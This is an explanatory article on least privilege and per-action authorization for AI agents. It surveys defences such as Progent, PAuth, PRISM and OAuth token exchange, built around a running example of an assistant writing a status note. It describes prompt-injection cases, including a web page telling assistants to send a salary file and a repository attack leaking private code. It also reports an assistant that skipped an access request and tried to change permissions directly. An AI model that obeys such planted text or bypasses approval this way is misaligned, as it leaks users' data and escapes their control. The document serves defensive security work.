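# Least privilege and context-sensitive authorization for AI agents that handle data of mixed sensitivity

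## How agents come to hold authority over sensitive data

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and makes tool calls to carry out a task. A tool call is a request for another system to read, write, send or change something, for example to open a file, search a mailbox or deliver a message. Agents that do office work often act through a person's own accounts, which give them access to data that varies in who may see it. Authorization is the decision whether to allow a particular request. This decision is harder for an agent than for most software because the same agent may read a confidential file and then write to an outsider.

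Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the permissions its current job needs. Context-sensitive authorization bases each decision on who is asking, for what purpose, which data is involved, who will receive it, and what has happened so far. Both ideas are older than language models, but they are hard to apply to a program whose next action nobody has specified in advance.

In a small example, Ana leads a project and has an assistant agent that works through her accounts. She asks it to write a status note and send it to her colleague Ben and to Carla, who works for an outside supplier. The assistant can access four sources.

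| Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| Project plan | Ana, Ben and Carla |
| Budget | Ana and Ben |
| Salary file | Ana alone |
| A supplier's web page | Anyone |

The web page is also untrusted, because nobody at Ana's firm controls what it contains. Ana is allowed to read all four sources and write to both colleagues, so she has permission for every step the assistant might take. But the assistant would leak data if it sent Carla a note quoting the budget, which Ben is allowed to see, or if it sent either colleague a line from the salary file.

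### From a request to an action

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe agents as models that call tools in a loop on a user's behalf. For Ana's note the loop runs like this:

1. Ana types her request. The runtime, which is the ordinary software around the model, places it in the context window, the text the model reads when it chooses its next step. Descriptions of the available tools go in as well.
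2. The model produces a structured request, such as "read file" with the name of the project plan.
3. The runtime carries out the request with credentials that it holds, for instance an access token for Ana's file store.
4. The runtime adds the result, here the text of the plan, to the context window.
5. The model reads the longer text and chooses again, until it finishes without a further call.

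Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that the model "never runs anything on its own". At step 2, the model emits text in a fixed format, which Anthropic's *Build a tool-using agent* describes as containing the tool's name, an identifier and the input. Other software can therefore refuse the request before step 3. An enforcement point is a component outside the model that can stop a tool call before it takes effect. Step 4 matters just as much, because once the assistant has opened the plan, the budget and the web page, all three are in the same stretch of text, and any of them may influence the next call.

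Such a call can involve up to four parties. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes the user who requested the task, the actor that chooses the action, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request. An AI company may host the model behind Ana's assistant while her employer operates the runtime and a third firm operates the mail service. The mail service receives a valid token for Ana's account and a message to deliver, but it has no record of what Ana told the assistant or which files were in the context window when the model composed the message. Authentication, the proof of who is calling, has succeeded, but it doesn't establish whether Ana wanted this text to reach Carla.

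Surapani and colleagues conclude that each tool call should be authorized separately, by checking whether the correct principal has authorized that specific action within the scope of the task. A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority others can state and check. Their scheme has five layers of principals: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tools. In a well-built system, authority only narrows from one layer to the next. Tools have an awkward double role, since the agent needs permission to read an inbox, for example, but strangers can also leave text there for it. The number of tools is also growing, and the review cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting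 models to other systems.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for computers that several people share in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of these, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their first reason is that a program with few privileges can do little damage by accident. They add that when somebody misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to audit.

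Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. The system then needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder are suspicious of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because authority may have changed since. Under fail-safe defaults, another of their principles, the system refuses any access that nobody has explicitly permitted. A mistake in such a system tends to cause a refusal, which people notice, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden things can allow access unnoticed for years. Saltzer and Schroeder offer their eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. If a design violates one, its builders should check carefully that they have dealt with the resulting problem or that it does not matter.

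To apply least privilege, someone has to know what Ana's assistant will need before it starts work. A status note needs the plan, perhaps the budget, and surely never the salary file. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast agents with phone apps. A developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks and declares its permissions at installation, and others can inspect the code to see whether it needs them. An agent has no such fixed code, only a request in ordinary language. In their example, a user asks for a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and touch nothing else in the account. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The permissions ought to change, but the context window now holds text that outsiders may have written. Clearing it is safe but discards useful work.

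Complete mediation is also hard to apply to agents that operate a browser through clicks and keystrokes, because a rule such as "send nothing to Carla about the budget" doesn't correspond to particular clicks or keystrokes. The model can't do the checking itself either. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that even if a guard correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. They also examined eleven real attacks on agent products to identify which security principles each one violated. At least four violated least privilege, including a data leak through Microsoft Copilot. Most of the eleven involved a failure to control where information flowed, which suggests that tighter permissions would be a partial remedy at best.

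### Ways to state who may do what

Both rules need some statement of permissions to check against, and four kinds are standard.

Role-based access control gives each user one or more roles and each role a set of privileges. For example, Ana may read the budget because she is the project lead, and whoever takes over that role gains the same access. The American standard for role-based access control is based on a model from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

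Attribute-based access control, as Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) defined it for US federal agencies, checks attributes of the person, the object, the operation and sometimes the surroundings against a policy. For example, a policy might let employees on a project open its budget from a company laptop until the project closes.

Relationship-based access control stores relations between people and objects, such as owner, editor or viewer, and derives permissions from them. Carla may read the plan because a record lists her as a viewer. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres et al., 2019) describes Google's system of this kind.

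A capability is an unforgeable ticket that names an object and proves that whoever presents it may use that object. The system checks the ticket and does not need to look up the holder on a list.

Any of the four models can express the table of Ana's sources. The status note is harder to express because the assistant reads with Ana's rights and then writes a new text for people who have fewer. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, traces the gap to assumptions that the classical models share: principals are human, resources don't change, the decision happens at the moment of access, and the trust boundaries are known. A note that a model has just composed from three files fits none of these assumptions very well.

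Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished control over who receives information from control over what the recipient then does with it. Their example was a taxpayer who shows income records to an adviser but wants to keep them from a firm that prepares mailing lists. They called the second kind of control "putting strings on information" and reported that systems providing it were rare and incomplete. The usual method is to attach a label that travels with the data and specifies who may read it.

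### Zero trust

Zero trust security later applied least privilege and complete mediation to company networks. Firms used to guard the edge of the network and let anyone inside reach many systems, so an intruder who got past the edge could move freely. A zero trust system checks each access request against current policy, wherever the request comes from. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), NIST's Special Publication 800-207, defines the aim as making accurate, least-privilege decisions on each request in a network that its owners should regard as already compromised.

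NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* lists seven tenets and calls them an ideal that a given organisation may not fully reach. Every data source and computing service is a resource to protect. The organisation secures all communication, including traffic inside its own network, and grants access to resources one session at a time. Access policy may draw on changing facts about the account, the device and the surroundings. No device is inherently trusted, so the organisation monitors the condition of every device. Authentication and authorization come before access and may have to be repeated during it. The organisation also collects data on all of this and uses it to improve its policies.

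The design separates access decisions from their enforcement. A policy decision point checks the request against policy, and a policy enforcement point opens, monitors and closes the connection accordingly. Rose and colleagues use an airport to explain why the location of these checks matters. Everyone in the boarding area has passed the same checkpoint and is equally trusted, and the checkpoint can't control what they do there. They therefore advise placing the checkpoint as close to the resource as possible and keeping the trusted zone behind it small. An assistant that has logged in once to Ana's whole account can reach every file she owns without passing another checkpoint.

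Rose and colleagues count applications and other non-human entities among the subjects that request access, so their design covers agents. But a session is a coarse unit for an agent. Rose and colleagues accept that a system may have evaluated its trust in the requester only "sometime recently", and an agent can read a good deal in that interval. Ana's assistant presents the same account, device and network address before it opens the salary file and a minute later, when it has opened it. The example attributes that Rose and colleagues give for dynamic policy are of the same sort: software versions, location, time of day and deviations from usual patterns of use. An organisation could add "what this program has read so far" to the list, but some component would have to keep an accurate record of it.

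### The confused deputy and prompt injection

A program can misuse authority that it legitimately holds. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the classic example, which he called a nearly true story, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. To collect statistics on how people used the programming language, the staff gave the compiler permission to write in its home directory, which held both the statistics file and the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

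The compiler was allowed to write to the billing file, but the customer was not. Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and had no way to express which one it meant to use for a given write. He considers having the compiler refuse file names in its home directory, but somebody might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and the list would need updating whenever someone added one. The staff tried a command that let a program declare whose authority it was using, but soon found applications that needed more than two sources of authority, and the rules for opening a file grew to fourteen logical operators.

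Capabilities remove the ambiguity because each one both names a file and authorizes writing to it. The company gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer gives it one for the output file. A customer who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler. Hardy had a stake in this conclusion, since he was senior architect at the company behind KeyKOS, an operating system based on capabilities, but the argument does not depend on trusting him.

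Prompt injection is text planted in data the agent reads that steers it towards actions its user did not ask for. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides an instruction in his CV for the model to approve it. In Ana's case, the supplier's web page might contain an instruction for any assistant that reads it to attach the latest salary file to its next message. The page's author has no right to that file but, like the outsider in Hardy's story, can use a channel meant for data to pass a request to a program that has that right. Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which untrusted content borrows the human user's authority.

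Agents are harder to protect than the likeness suggests. In SQL injection, the attack in David C's title, an intruder types database commands into a field meant for data. Programmers can prevent this completely with queries that keep commands separate from data, whatever the data contains. A language model doesn't separate them, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks that probably nobody will ever fully cure the fault, though builders can reduce how often it happens and how much harm it does. Hardy's remedy is also less effective here. His compiler's code fixed which ticket served which purpose, but Ana's assistant chooses its next tool call after reading the hostile page. If it holds one ticket for the salary file and another for writing to Carla, it can present both, and both are valid.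 Capabilities still limit the harm to what the assistant's tickets allow.

Christodorescu and colleagues explain that an agent cannot ignore every instruction that does not come from its user, because it must follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. An agent summarizing a GitLab issue may also read there that the issue depends on another, and would do well to summarize both. In their view, useful instructions like these differ from attacks in where they come from and how much they change the task, and current agents are poor at establishing where an instruction came from.

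### Harm without an attacker

Suppose the web page is harmless and everyone involved is honest. The assistant reads the plan, finds a milestone delayed, opens the budget to learn why, and writes to Ben and Carla that the team has postponed the work because money is short. The explanation is good, but the supplier now knows something about Ana's finances that may hurt her in the next negotiation. Ana was allowed both to open the budget and to write to Carla.

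Tallam makes the general case with three cooperating agents, two that retrieve data from different sources and one that combines the results for a user. Even if no text could trick these agents, someone must still establish whether each retrieval was proper, whose authority an agent carries when another agent gives it work, whether the user may see the combined results, and what should happen to results already derived when a permission lapses partway through. Tallam names everyday causes, such as an outdated record of team membership or a membership change that reaches other systems too slowly. Tallam works for Kamiwaza AI, a vendor, and describes the supporting evidence from a production system as preliminary, so how often such failures occur remains uncertain. The structure alone makes them possible, as the example of Ana's note shows. These failures are also independent of prompt injection.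 Preventing injection would still leave the budget in Carla's inbox, and accurate permission records would not stop the web page from misdirecting an assistant that is entitled to read the salary file.

### Questions that Ana's note raises

Ana's request names two recipients but no files. Which of the four sources should the assistant be able to open, and who or what decides that from one sentence? The mail service receives only a token for Ana's account, so what would prove that she asked for this note to go to these people? Should the assistant's permission to write to Carla depend on whether it has already opened the budget?

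Part of the difficulty is that a sentence may draw on the budget without containing any of its figures, and somebody has to decide whether Carla may read it. Ben may also be able to work out a salary without opening the salary file, by combining the plan, which shows who works on what and for how long, with the staff total in the budget.

What the assistant should be allowed to do may also depend on what happened earlier in the session. One question is whether it should still be able to open the salary file after reading the web page. Another is whether Ana's early instruction to keep money out of the note will survive if the session grows so long that a summary replaces its beginning. When the software cannot settle one of these questions, it can refuse or ask Ana. But she delegated the note to avoid writing it herself, and if the assistant asks too often, she may start approving requests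 without reading them.

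## Granting only the permissions a task needs

Before Ana's assistant makes its first tool call, a person or program has to turn her one-sentence request into a smaller set of permissions than her accounts allow. The coarsest way is to remove some tools. The runtime can also limit when the assistant uses a tool, which files and recipients it names, how much text the tool returns, and what the assistant passes to other agents.

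### Five levels at which to narrow a grant

The runtime chooses which tool descriptions to place in the context window. For a status note, the assistant needs to read files, fetch a web page and send mail. It does not need to delete files or change who may open them, so the runtime can leave those tools out. The enforcement point must also refuse calls to them, because a model can output the name of a tool that nobody described to it. This level of restriction is easy to apply but does not protect the salary file, since the tool that opens the project plan can open that file too.

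The permissions a task needs also change from step to step. After the assistant has fetched the supplier's page, it no longer needs the web, and it needs the mail tool only once it has a draft. AgenTRIM is a framework that filters tools at each step. Withdrawing web access early helps prevent leaks because a web address can carry data. An injected instruction could make the assistant request a page whose address contains a line from the budget, and the site's owner could then read that line in the server's log.

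Limits on a tool's arguments keep the salary file closed. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, distinguish an operator, such as "transfer money", from an operation, which also fixes the details, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". OAuth, the web standard through which a user lets one program act on an account held with another, grants permission for operators, so permission to send mail as Ana covers any text to anyone. A grant limited to the status note would let the file tool open only the project plan and the mail tool write only to Ben and Carla. Sharma and colleagues point out that a general ceiling can't replace this kind of specific grant. A company rule that caps payments at $500 does not entitle an agent to pay $499 when its user asked for $100.

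A permitted call can still return more data than the task needs. Suppose the note has to mention whether one milestone is over its allocation. Reading the whole budget would answer that, but it would also put the staff total into the context window. A tool that returned only the status of a named milestone would avoid this. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks tool calls against written rules. It gives a cruder example of a limit, a rule that lets the agent read email only if it requests the 20 latest messages. A limit like that needs no new tool, but someone would have to build the milestone tool.

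The assistant may also start a sub-agent to read the supplier's page. Surapani and colleagues warn that sub-agents can have their own memories and credentials, which can allow authority to drift. This sub-agent needs only web access. If that is all it has, an instruction on the page could still mislead it, and perhaps plant a false statement in the summary it returns, but could not make it open Ana's files.

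### Over-privilege in practice

Few grants are limited to the permissions a task needs, and the problem is older than AI agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a 2023 Microsoft analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, though some of the rest may exist for emergencies. It also cites *Characterizing the Security of GitHub CI Workflows* (Koishybayev and colleagues, 2022), which classed 99.8% of 447,000 workflows as over-privileged. A workflow on GitHub, a site that hosts code, is a script that runs automatically, for instance to test a program whenever someone changes it. These workflows were over-privileged even though a workflow does much the same thing on each run, which makes its needs about as predictable as a program's can be.

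Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant on GitHub. Its user connects it with a classic personal access token, a kind of password for programs, that has the broad "repo" scope. The assistant can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can open. The user works with 50 repositories, 48 of them private. If the user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools on that repository alone. If each of the 40 tools works on each repository, the token allows about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository for a task that needs two.

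In 2025, researchers at Invariant Labs reported an attack that exploits this excess access. An instruction planted in a public repository could steer an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing their contents. A fine-grained token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented the attack. But the user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the task after that may involve another repository. A user who tires of issuing a new token each time may go back to the broad one.

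Broad grants would do less harm if agents reliably picked the narrowest tool that works. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this on eleven models with 544 invented scenarios. Each scenario has one task and six tools, three with lower and three with higher privileges, and any of the six can complete the task. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that this was so. Writing p for a tool's privilege level, the agent's choice of tool h is over-privileged if some sufficient tool l, which the agent has not yet ruled out, satisfies

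p(l) < p(h)

Six of the eleven models made such a choice in more than 30% of the scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were below 10%. The scenarios closest to Ana's were those where the broader tool exposed more data than the task required, and in these the rates ranged from 1.0% to 54.5%.

These rates come from tests in which Yang and colleagues made calls to the lower-privilege tools fail, with errors such as a lost connection, and gave the agent up to five turns. GPT-5.2 began with a higher-privilege tool in 5 scenarios. In 13 it switched to one after trying a single lower-privilege tool, and in 35 after trying two, so most of its lapses were reactions to errors. A person whose first two tools had failed might also doubt the third. Still, connections fail in ordinary office work. If Ana's assistant responded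 to a failed read of the plan by exporting her whole project folder, the export might include the salary file.

Labelling the tools helps somewhat. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) added each tool's privilege class and cost to its description and ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. Over-privileged choices fell by up to 19.3 percentage points, which was half the earlier rate, while irrelevant information in the same format did not have this effect. On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the move to a powerful tool until the agent had tried the others. Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. In the best configuration, agents completed 51.1% of scenarios without a high-privilege tool, up from 18.8%. The rest still ended in failure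 or with a tool the task didn't need.

### Rules written from the request

An agent's own restraint is therefore not enough, and an enforcement point needs a list of permissions to enforce. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests credentials limited to one task, using a reviewed set of permitted actions and resources that the researchers supply for each task. This is a sound way to test enforcement, but Ana has no such list, so her case depends on systems that can derive one.

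Progent uses a language model to write the policy. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes a set of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. For Ana, the policy might let the file tool open the project plan, the web tool fetch the supplier's page, and the mail tool send messages to Ben or Carla.

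Ordinary code then decides whether to allow each tool call. It first checks the rules that forbid calls to that tool. If none applies, it allows the call if the conditions of an allowing rule are met. If no rule matches, it blocks the call and sends the agent an explanation so that the agent can try something else. A user can add Progent to an existing agent as a proxy by changing the addresses the agent uses to reach its model and tools. The proxy cannot check tools inside the agent that bypass those addresses.

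Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, travel, Slack messages and office work while attackers plant instructions in the data the agents read. With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and in 2.5% with the initial policy alone. The rate fell to 1.0% when Progent could also revise the policy during the task, even though the simulated user approved every extension. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it, though some models completed slightly fewer.

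The AgentDojo comparison also supports limits on tool arguments. One rival defence uses a model to select the tools a task needs and removes the rest. It reduced task completion more than Progent did and let more attacks through, because it must either block a tool or allow every use of it. There is less evidence about sub-agents. Progent can apply a separate policy to each one, but in a test with a coordinator and six specialists, Shi and colleagues applied one policy to the whole group, reasoning that all seven worked for the same user.

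The AgentDojo figures give Ana little evidence on whether a model can pick out the files an agent should read. Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in advance for every task, so the test mainly concerns what agents send and change. Progent also leaves the text of a message unrestricted unless a rule limits it. In *Progent*'s running example, the agent may send a Slack message with any content to a user named alice. A similar rule for the status note would let the assistant quote the budget to Carla. Shi and colleagues place such cases outside Progent's scope because it cannot stop an attack that stays within the privileges the task needs.

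### Calls predicted from the wording

PAuth, proposed by Sharma and colleagues, moves the authorization decision to the services that receive the calls. In their example, a user tells an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000.

1. The user signs the text of the task, and both banks receive it.
2. A language model at each bank translates the text into a short program in a restricted language. Ordinary code works out from the program which call the bank should expect. Chase expects a transfer to Citi of the balance divided by four, on condition that the balance exceeds $1,000.
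3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200, with a signature that ties the figure to the query that produced it.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches Citi's signed figure. Chase checks the signature and the condition, does the division and pays.

If an injected instruction changes the amount to $301 or the payee to John, the call no longer matches Chase's own calculation, so Chase prompts the user to confirm before proceeding.

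To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues assembled 100 tasks, most of them from AgentDojo. They replayed the legitimate calls and then issued 634 others that changed an amount or a recipient, used a tool outside the task, or skipped a condition. PAuth blocked all 634, meaning that each needed the user's approval to go ahead. After the researchers reworded the vague tasks, PAuth let all 100 run without asking the user for approval. With the original wording, it did so for 71, and the user could still approve the calls in the other 29.

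Sharma and colleagues argue that a mistranslation by a bank's model would rarely let a bad call through, because the faulty program would have to predict that exact call. This seems right when an attacker chooses the amount or account number. It is less convincing when the agent and the service misread a request in the same way, as two language models may well do. PAuth also reduces privacy, because every service involved reads the whole task. Ana's mail provider would learn what she had asked her file store for.

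PAuth works by exact matching, but it cannot predict the free text a model will write, so it represents that text with a placeholder that no actual value can match. The body of Ana's note would be such text, so the mail service would ask her to approve it before sending. She may want that for a message to an outside supplier, but if she has to approve every internal message as well, the assistant saves her less work.

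### Roles learned by removing tools

A model's opinion about what a task needs may simply be wrong, so PRISM tests the question by experiment. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, run an agent in a sandbox, a sealed environment that they can reset after each run, and take tools away to see whether the task still succeeds. With the other tools held fixed, they define

necessity of a tool = P(success with the tool) − P(success without it)

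In one case, an operations assistant with 47 tools had to find a failed release in the logs and file a bug report. Removing the tool that reads cloud files cut its success rate from 0.93 to 0.05, and removing the tool that creates issues cut it to 0.08. Removing the command line made no measurable difference, although the assistant had used it in 31% of its runs with full access. Without the command line, the assistant read a copy of the logs through the cloud file tool. Granting permissions based on past use would have kept the command line, the most dangerous of the three tools, even though the task did not need it.

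Nobody can test every combination of tools, so Luo and colleagues spend 512 sandbox runs on each benchmark and train a model to predict how the untested combinations would perform. They then group tasks with similar needs into roles, 6.7 on average. A second model assigns each new task to a role using only the task's description, and its assignments were correct 94.6% of the time. They compared this method with full access and with Progent. The figures for tools and completed tasks come from three benchmarks, and those in the last column come from 486 injection cases in AgentDojo.

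| Grant | Tools available | Tasks completed | Injection cases in which a high-risk action ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 45.7 | 79.4% | 58.2% |
| Progent, with hand-written policies | 14.0 | 76.3% | 20.5% |
| PRISM | 9.9 | 78.2% | 6.1% |

PRISM's loss of 1.2 percentage points in completed tasks could be due to chance. Progent's 20.5% is compatible with the 1.0% from its own test because the conditions differed. Luo and colleagues used different models, wrote Progent's policies themselves with one template for each class of task, and counted any case in which a high-risk action ran. Their comparison also deserves some caution because they configured a rival to their own system.

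The number of tools is also a rough measure of danger, because some tools lead to others. If one tool returns a password that another accepts, an attacker who controls the first can reach the second. Luo and colleagues call the share of all high-risk tools that an attacker can reach from a single compromised tool the "blast radius":

blast radius = reachable high-risk tools ÷ all high-risk tools

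PRISM chooses each role's tools to keep the blast radius low for the worst starting point. The blast radius was 15.9% with this step and 27.3% without it, while the share of completed tasks was nearly the same.

All of this depends on how well the sandbox imitates real work. Luo and colleagues note that their simulated tools return a narrower range of results than real ones, and that new kinds of task would lower the success rate until someone updated the roles. When most tools were missing, PRISM predicted whether a task would succeed with 81.4% accuracy, so a new role probably needs a human check. PRISM also grants access to whole tools, so a role for writing and sending status notes would include the file tool and therefore access to the salary file. Ana would still need limits on the tool's arguments.

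### What the request leaves open

It is often hard to tell from a user's request which permissions the task will need. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user tells an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent should have permission only to find that email. The list turns out to include summarizing recent mail and sending a Slack message, so the agent needs three more tools that nobody could have predicted from the request. A fixed set of permissions would either stop the task or have to be broad enough from the start to cover whatever an email might contain. Progent can extend its policy during the task if someone approves. Only 6% of the policy changes on AgentDojo were extensions, but many read-only tools were already allowed, so there was less to extend.

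Vague wording causes trouble even when the agent has nothing to discover. In one of the original tasks in PAuth's test, the agent must invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels", with details in a message from Bob. The reworded version gives her name, her email address and two channels. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem from authorization, and they are right that OAuth grants too much even when a request is clear. They suggest that the agent fill in the missing details and show the user the new text to sign. But to find Bob's message, the agent has to read Slack before any signed task permits it to. An instruction planted in what it reads could also supply the wrong address, and the user would have to notice the error before signing.

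Progent has the same weakness at an earlier stage. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that its model may write too broad a policy when a task is ambiguous. PRISM is more cautious when it cannot tell which role a task belongs to. It grants only the tools that the two most likely roles share and asks the user about the others. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

Ana specifies who should receive the note but is vague about which sources to use, so the assistant can choose sources based on what the recipients may see. Of her three internal files, only the project plan is open to both Ben and Carla. A cautious first grant would let the assistant read the plan and the supplier's page and send mail to Ben and Carla, which is enough to report that a milestone is late. The assistant would need the budget to explain the delay, but it's unclear from Ana's request whether she wants Carla to have an explanation.

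## Proving authority for each action

A narrow grant helps Ana only if the services her assistant calls can tell what the grant covers. A token for her whole account does not contain that information. A better proof would show who is acting, for whom, and which single action the assistant may take. But first someone has to decide whose permissions the proof should be based on.

### Whose permissions count

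An agent can act with its user's permissions, with its own, or only with those that both hold. Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners and experts on AI governance for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* and report that company agents usually run with their creator's permissions. One interviewee, who works in healthcare, described a person cleared to read protected health information (PHI) who builds an agent and shares it with an uncleared colleague. Speaking as the colleague, the interviewee said, "now I get access to the PHI by using that agent". The records system checks the builder's permissions and allows the read. The interviewee was raising a concern, not reporting a recorded incident, but a check on the builder's permissions would not prevent it.

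Giving the agent its own account creates a different problem. In *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece in Biometric Update, product leader Vivek Vuppala describes a test of an assistant that could file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly. With a shared administrator account, it could have succeeded, and the log would have recorded only that account, not the person who wanted the access or anyone who approved it.

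The third option allows a call only if it falls within both sets of permissions:

permitted calls = the agent's permissions ∩ the requesting person's permissions

The symbol ∩ means "what the two have in common". The uncleared colleague has no access to health records, so the agent cannot read them for that colleague. If Ben asked Ana's assistant why a milestone was late, it could consult the budget but not the salary file. When Ana asks, her permissions cover all four sources, so the limit has to come from the grant for the task.

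This rule can also block reasonable work. A hospital might want an agent to tell staff how many patients the hospital admitted last week, which requires counting records those staff aren't allowed to read. The hospital could give that job to a separate service that reads the records and returns only the count. Vuppala's design for the dashboard uses a similar separation. The assistant is only allowed to file a request, while a provisioning service has permission to change access and acts on the approved record.

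Gallo (2026), in *Beyond Proof of Possession*, extends the limit to a chain of agents. Let C₀ be the set of actions and resources that the original request carried authority for, and Cᵢ the set at step i. Each step must satisfy

Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ

so that every set contains nothing beyond the one before it. An agent in the middle may have its own access to health records, but it cannot use that access for a request that began without it. To apply this rule, the records system has to know where the request began.

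### What the OAuth standards add

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which a program can present without further proof that it is entitled to use them, as *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) explains. The token often contains signed statements, known as claims, about who issued it, which service it is for, which user it concerns, what it permits and when it expires. Ana's mail service can therefore establish that an issuer it trusts granted access to her account until a certain time, but not who is presenting the token. Anyone who copies the token from a log can use it. Some services do not require a token at all. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan by the security firm Knostic in which all of roughly 2,000 Model Context Protocol servers lacked authentication, though the protocol now supports OAuth as an option.

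RFC 8693 is the standard for token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another. For Ana's note, the exchange could work like this:

1. The runtime sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents Ana, and an actor token, which represents the assistant. It also names the service it wants to use and the permissions it needs there.
2. The server checks both tokens against its policy. Ana's token may contain a "may_act" claim that names the assistant as someone allowed to act for her.
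3. The server issues a new token with Ana as its subject and the assistant in an "act" claim.

The mail service can now distinguish the assistant's calls from Ana's. Jones and colleagues call this arrangement delegation. In impersonation, the new token identifies only Ana, so the mail service cannot detect that anyone else is involved. A request without an actor token can produce only impersonation. The authorization server decides whether to issue tokens that name both parties.

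The new token can be narrower than the old one, but a single exchange that names two permissions and two services requests both permissions at both services. A runtime that needs only to read from the file store and write to the mail service should therefore make two separate requests.

Token exchange can also record a chain of agents by placing one "act" claim inside another, but the receiving service must base its decision on the subject and the current actor and treat earlier actors as information only. If the shared health agent submits its builder's token as the subject, the new token names the builder and the agent but not the uncleared colleague. McGuinness (2026) writes in the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. The draft would provide separate fields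 for the registered program, the person who authorizes the action and the actor who carries it out.

According to Biometric Update, RFC 9396, the standard for rich authorization requests, lets a program request permission for one action on one resource, such as viewing a single dashboard. Ana's runtime could then ask for permission to send one message instead of to use her mail. But neither this standard nor token exchange determines what Ana may delegate. Her employer has to decide that, and the mail service has to enforce it.

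### What possession of a key shows

Proof of possession makes a stolen token useless by itself. *RFC 9449* describes a version in which the program holds a private signing key and the authorization server ties the token to the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. With every request, the program sends a freshly signed proof containing the type of request, the web address it goes to, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token (a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the data does). A thief who has the token but not the private key cannot make this proof. The service can also record the identifiers and refuse repeats, although this is difficult when several servers behind one address don't share a record.

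The proof does not cover the body of the request. Many mail services receive every message at the same web address, with the recipient and the text in the body, so a proof made for a message to Ben would also match a message to Carla. Fett and colleagues left the body out to keep the method simple, and they rely on the encrypted connection to protect it in transit. Encryption does not help if the assistant entered the wrong recipient before the runtime signs.

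Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, propose keeping private keys in a secure module outside the context window. An injected instruction then cannot make the model reveal a key, because the model has never seen it. The instruction may still make the model request a harmful call, and if the module signs every request, that call will carry a valid proof. Fett and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in web programs, where an attacker who can run code inside the program can make it produce new proofs.

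Gallo goes further in objecting to reliance on possession, because the shared health agent presents the same key and token whether the cleared builder or the uncleared colleague has asked for the records. The two calls should get different answers, but they can't be told apart by the key. Gallo therefore requires a "proof of relationship", which shows that a call validly continues a particular earlier step. He accepts proof of possession as evidence of who controls a key, but denies that it settles what the holder may do in the present case.

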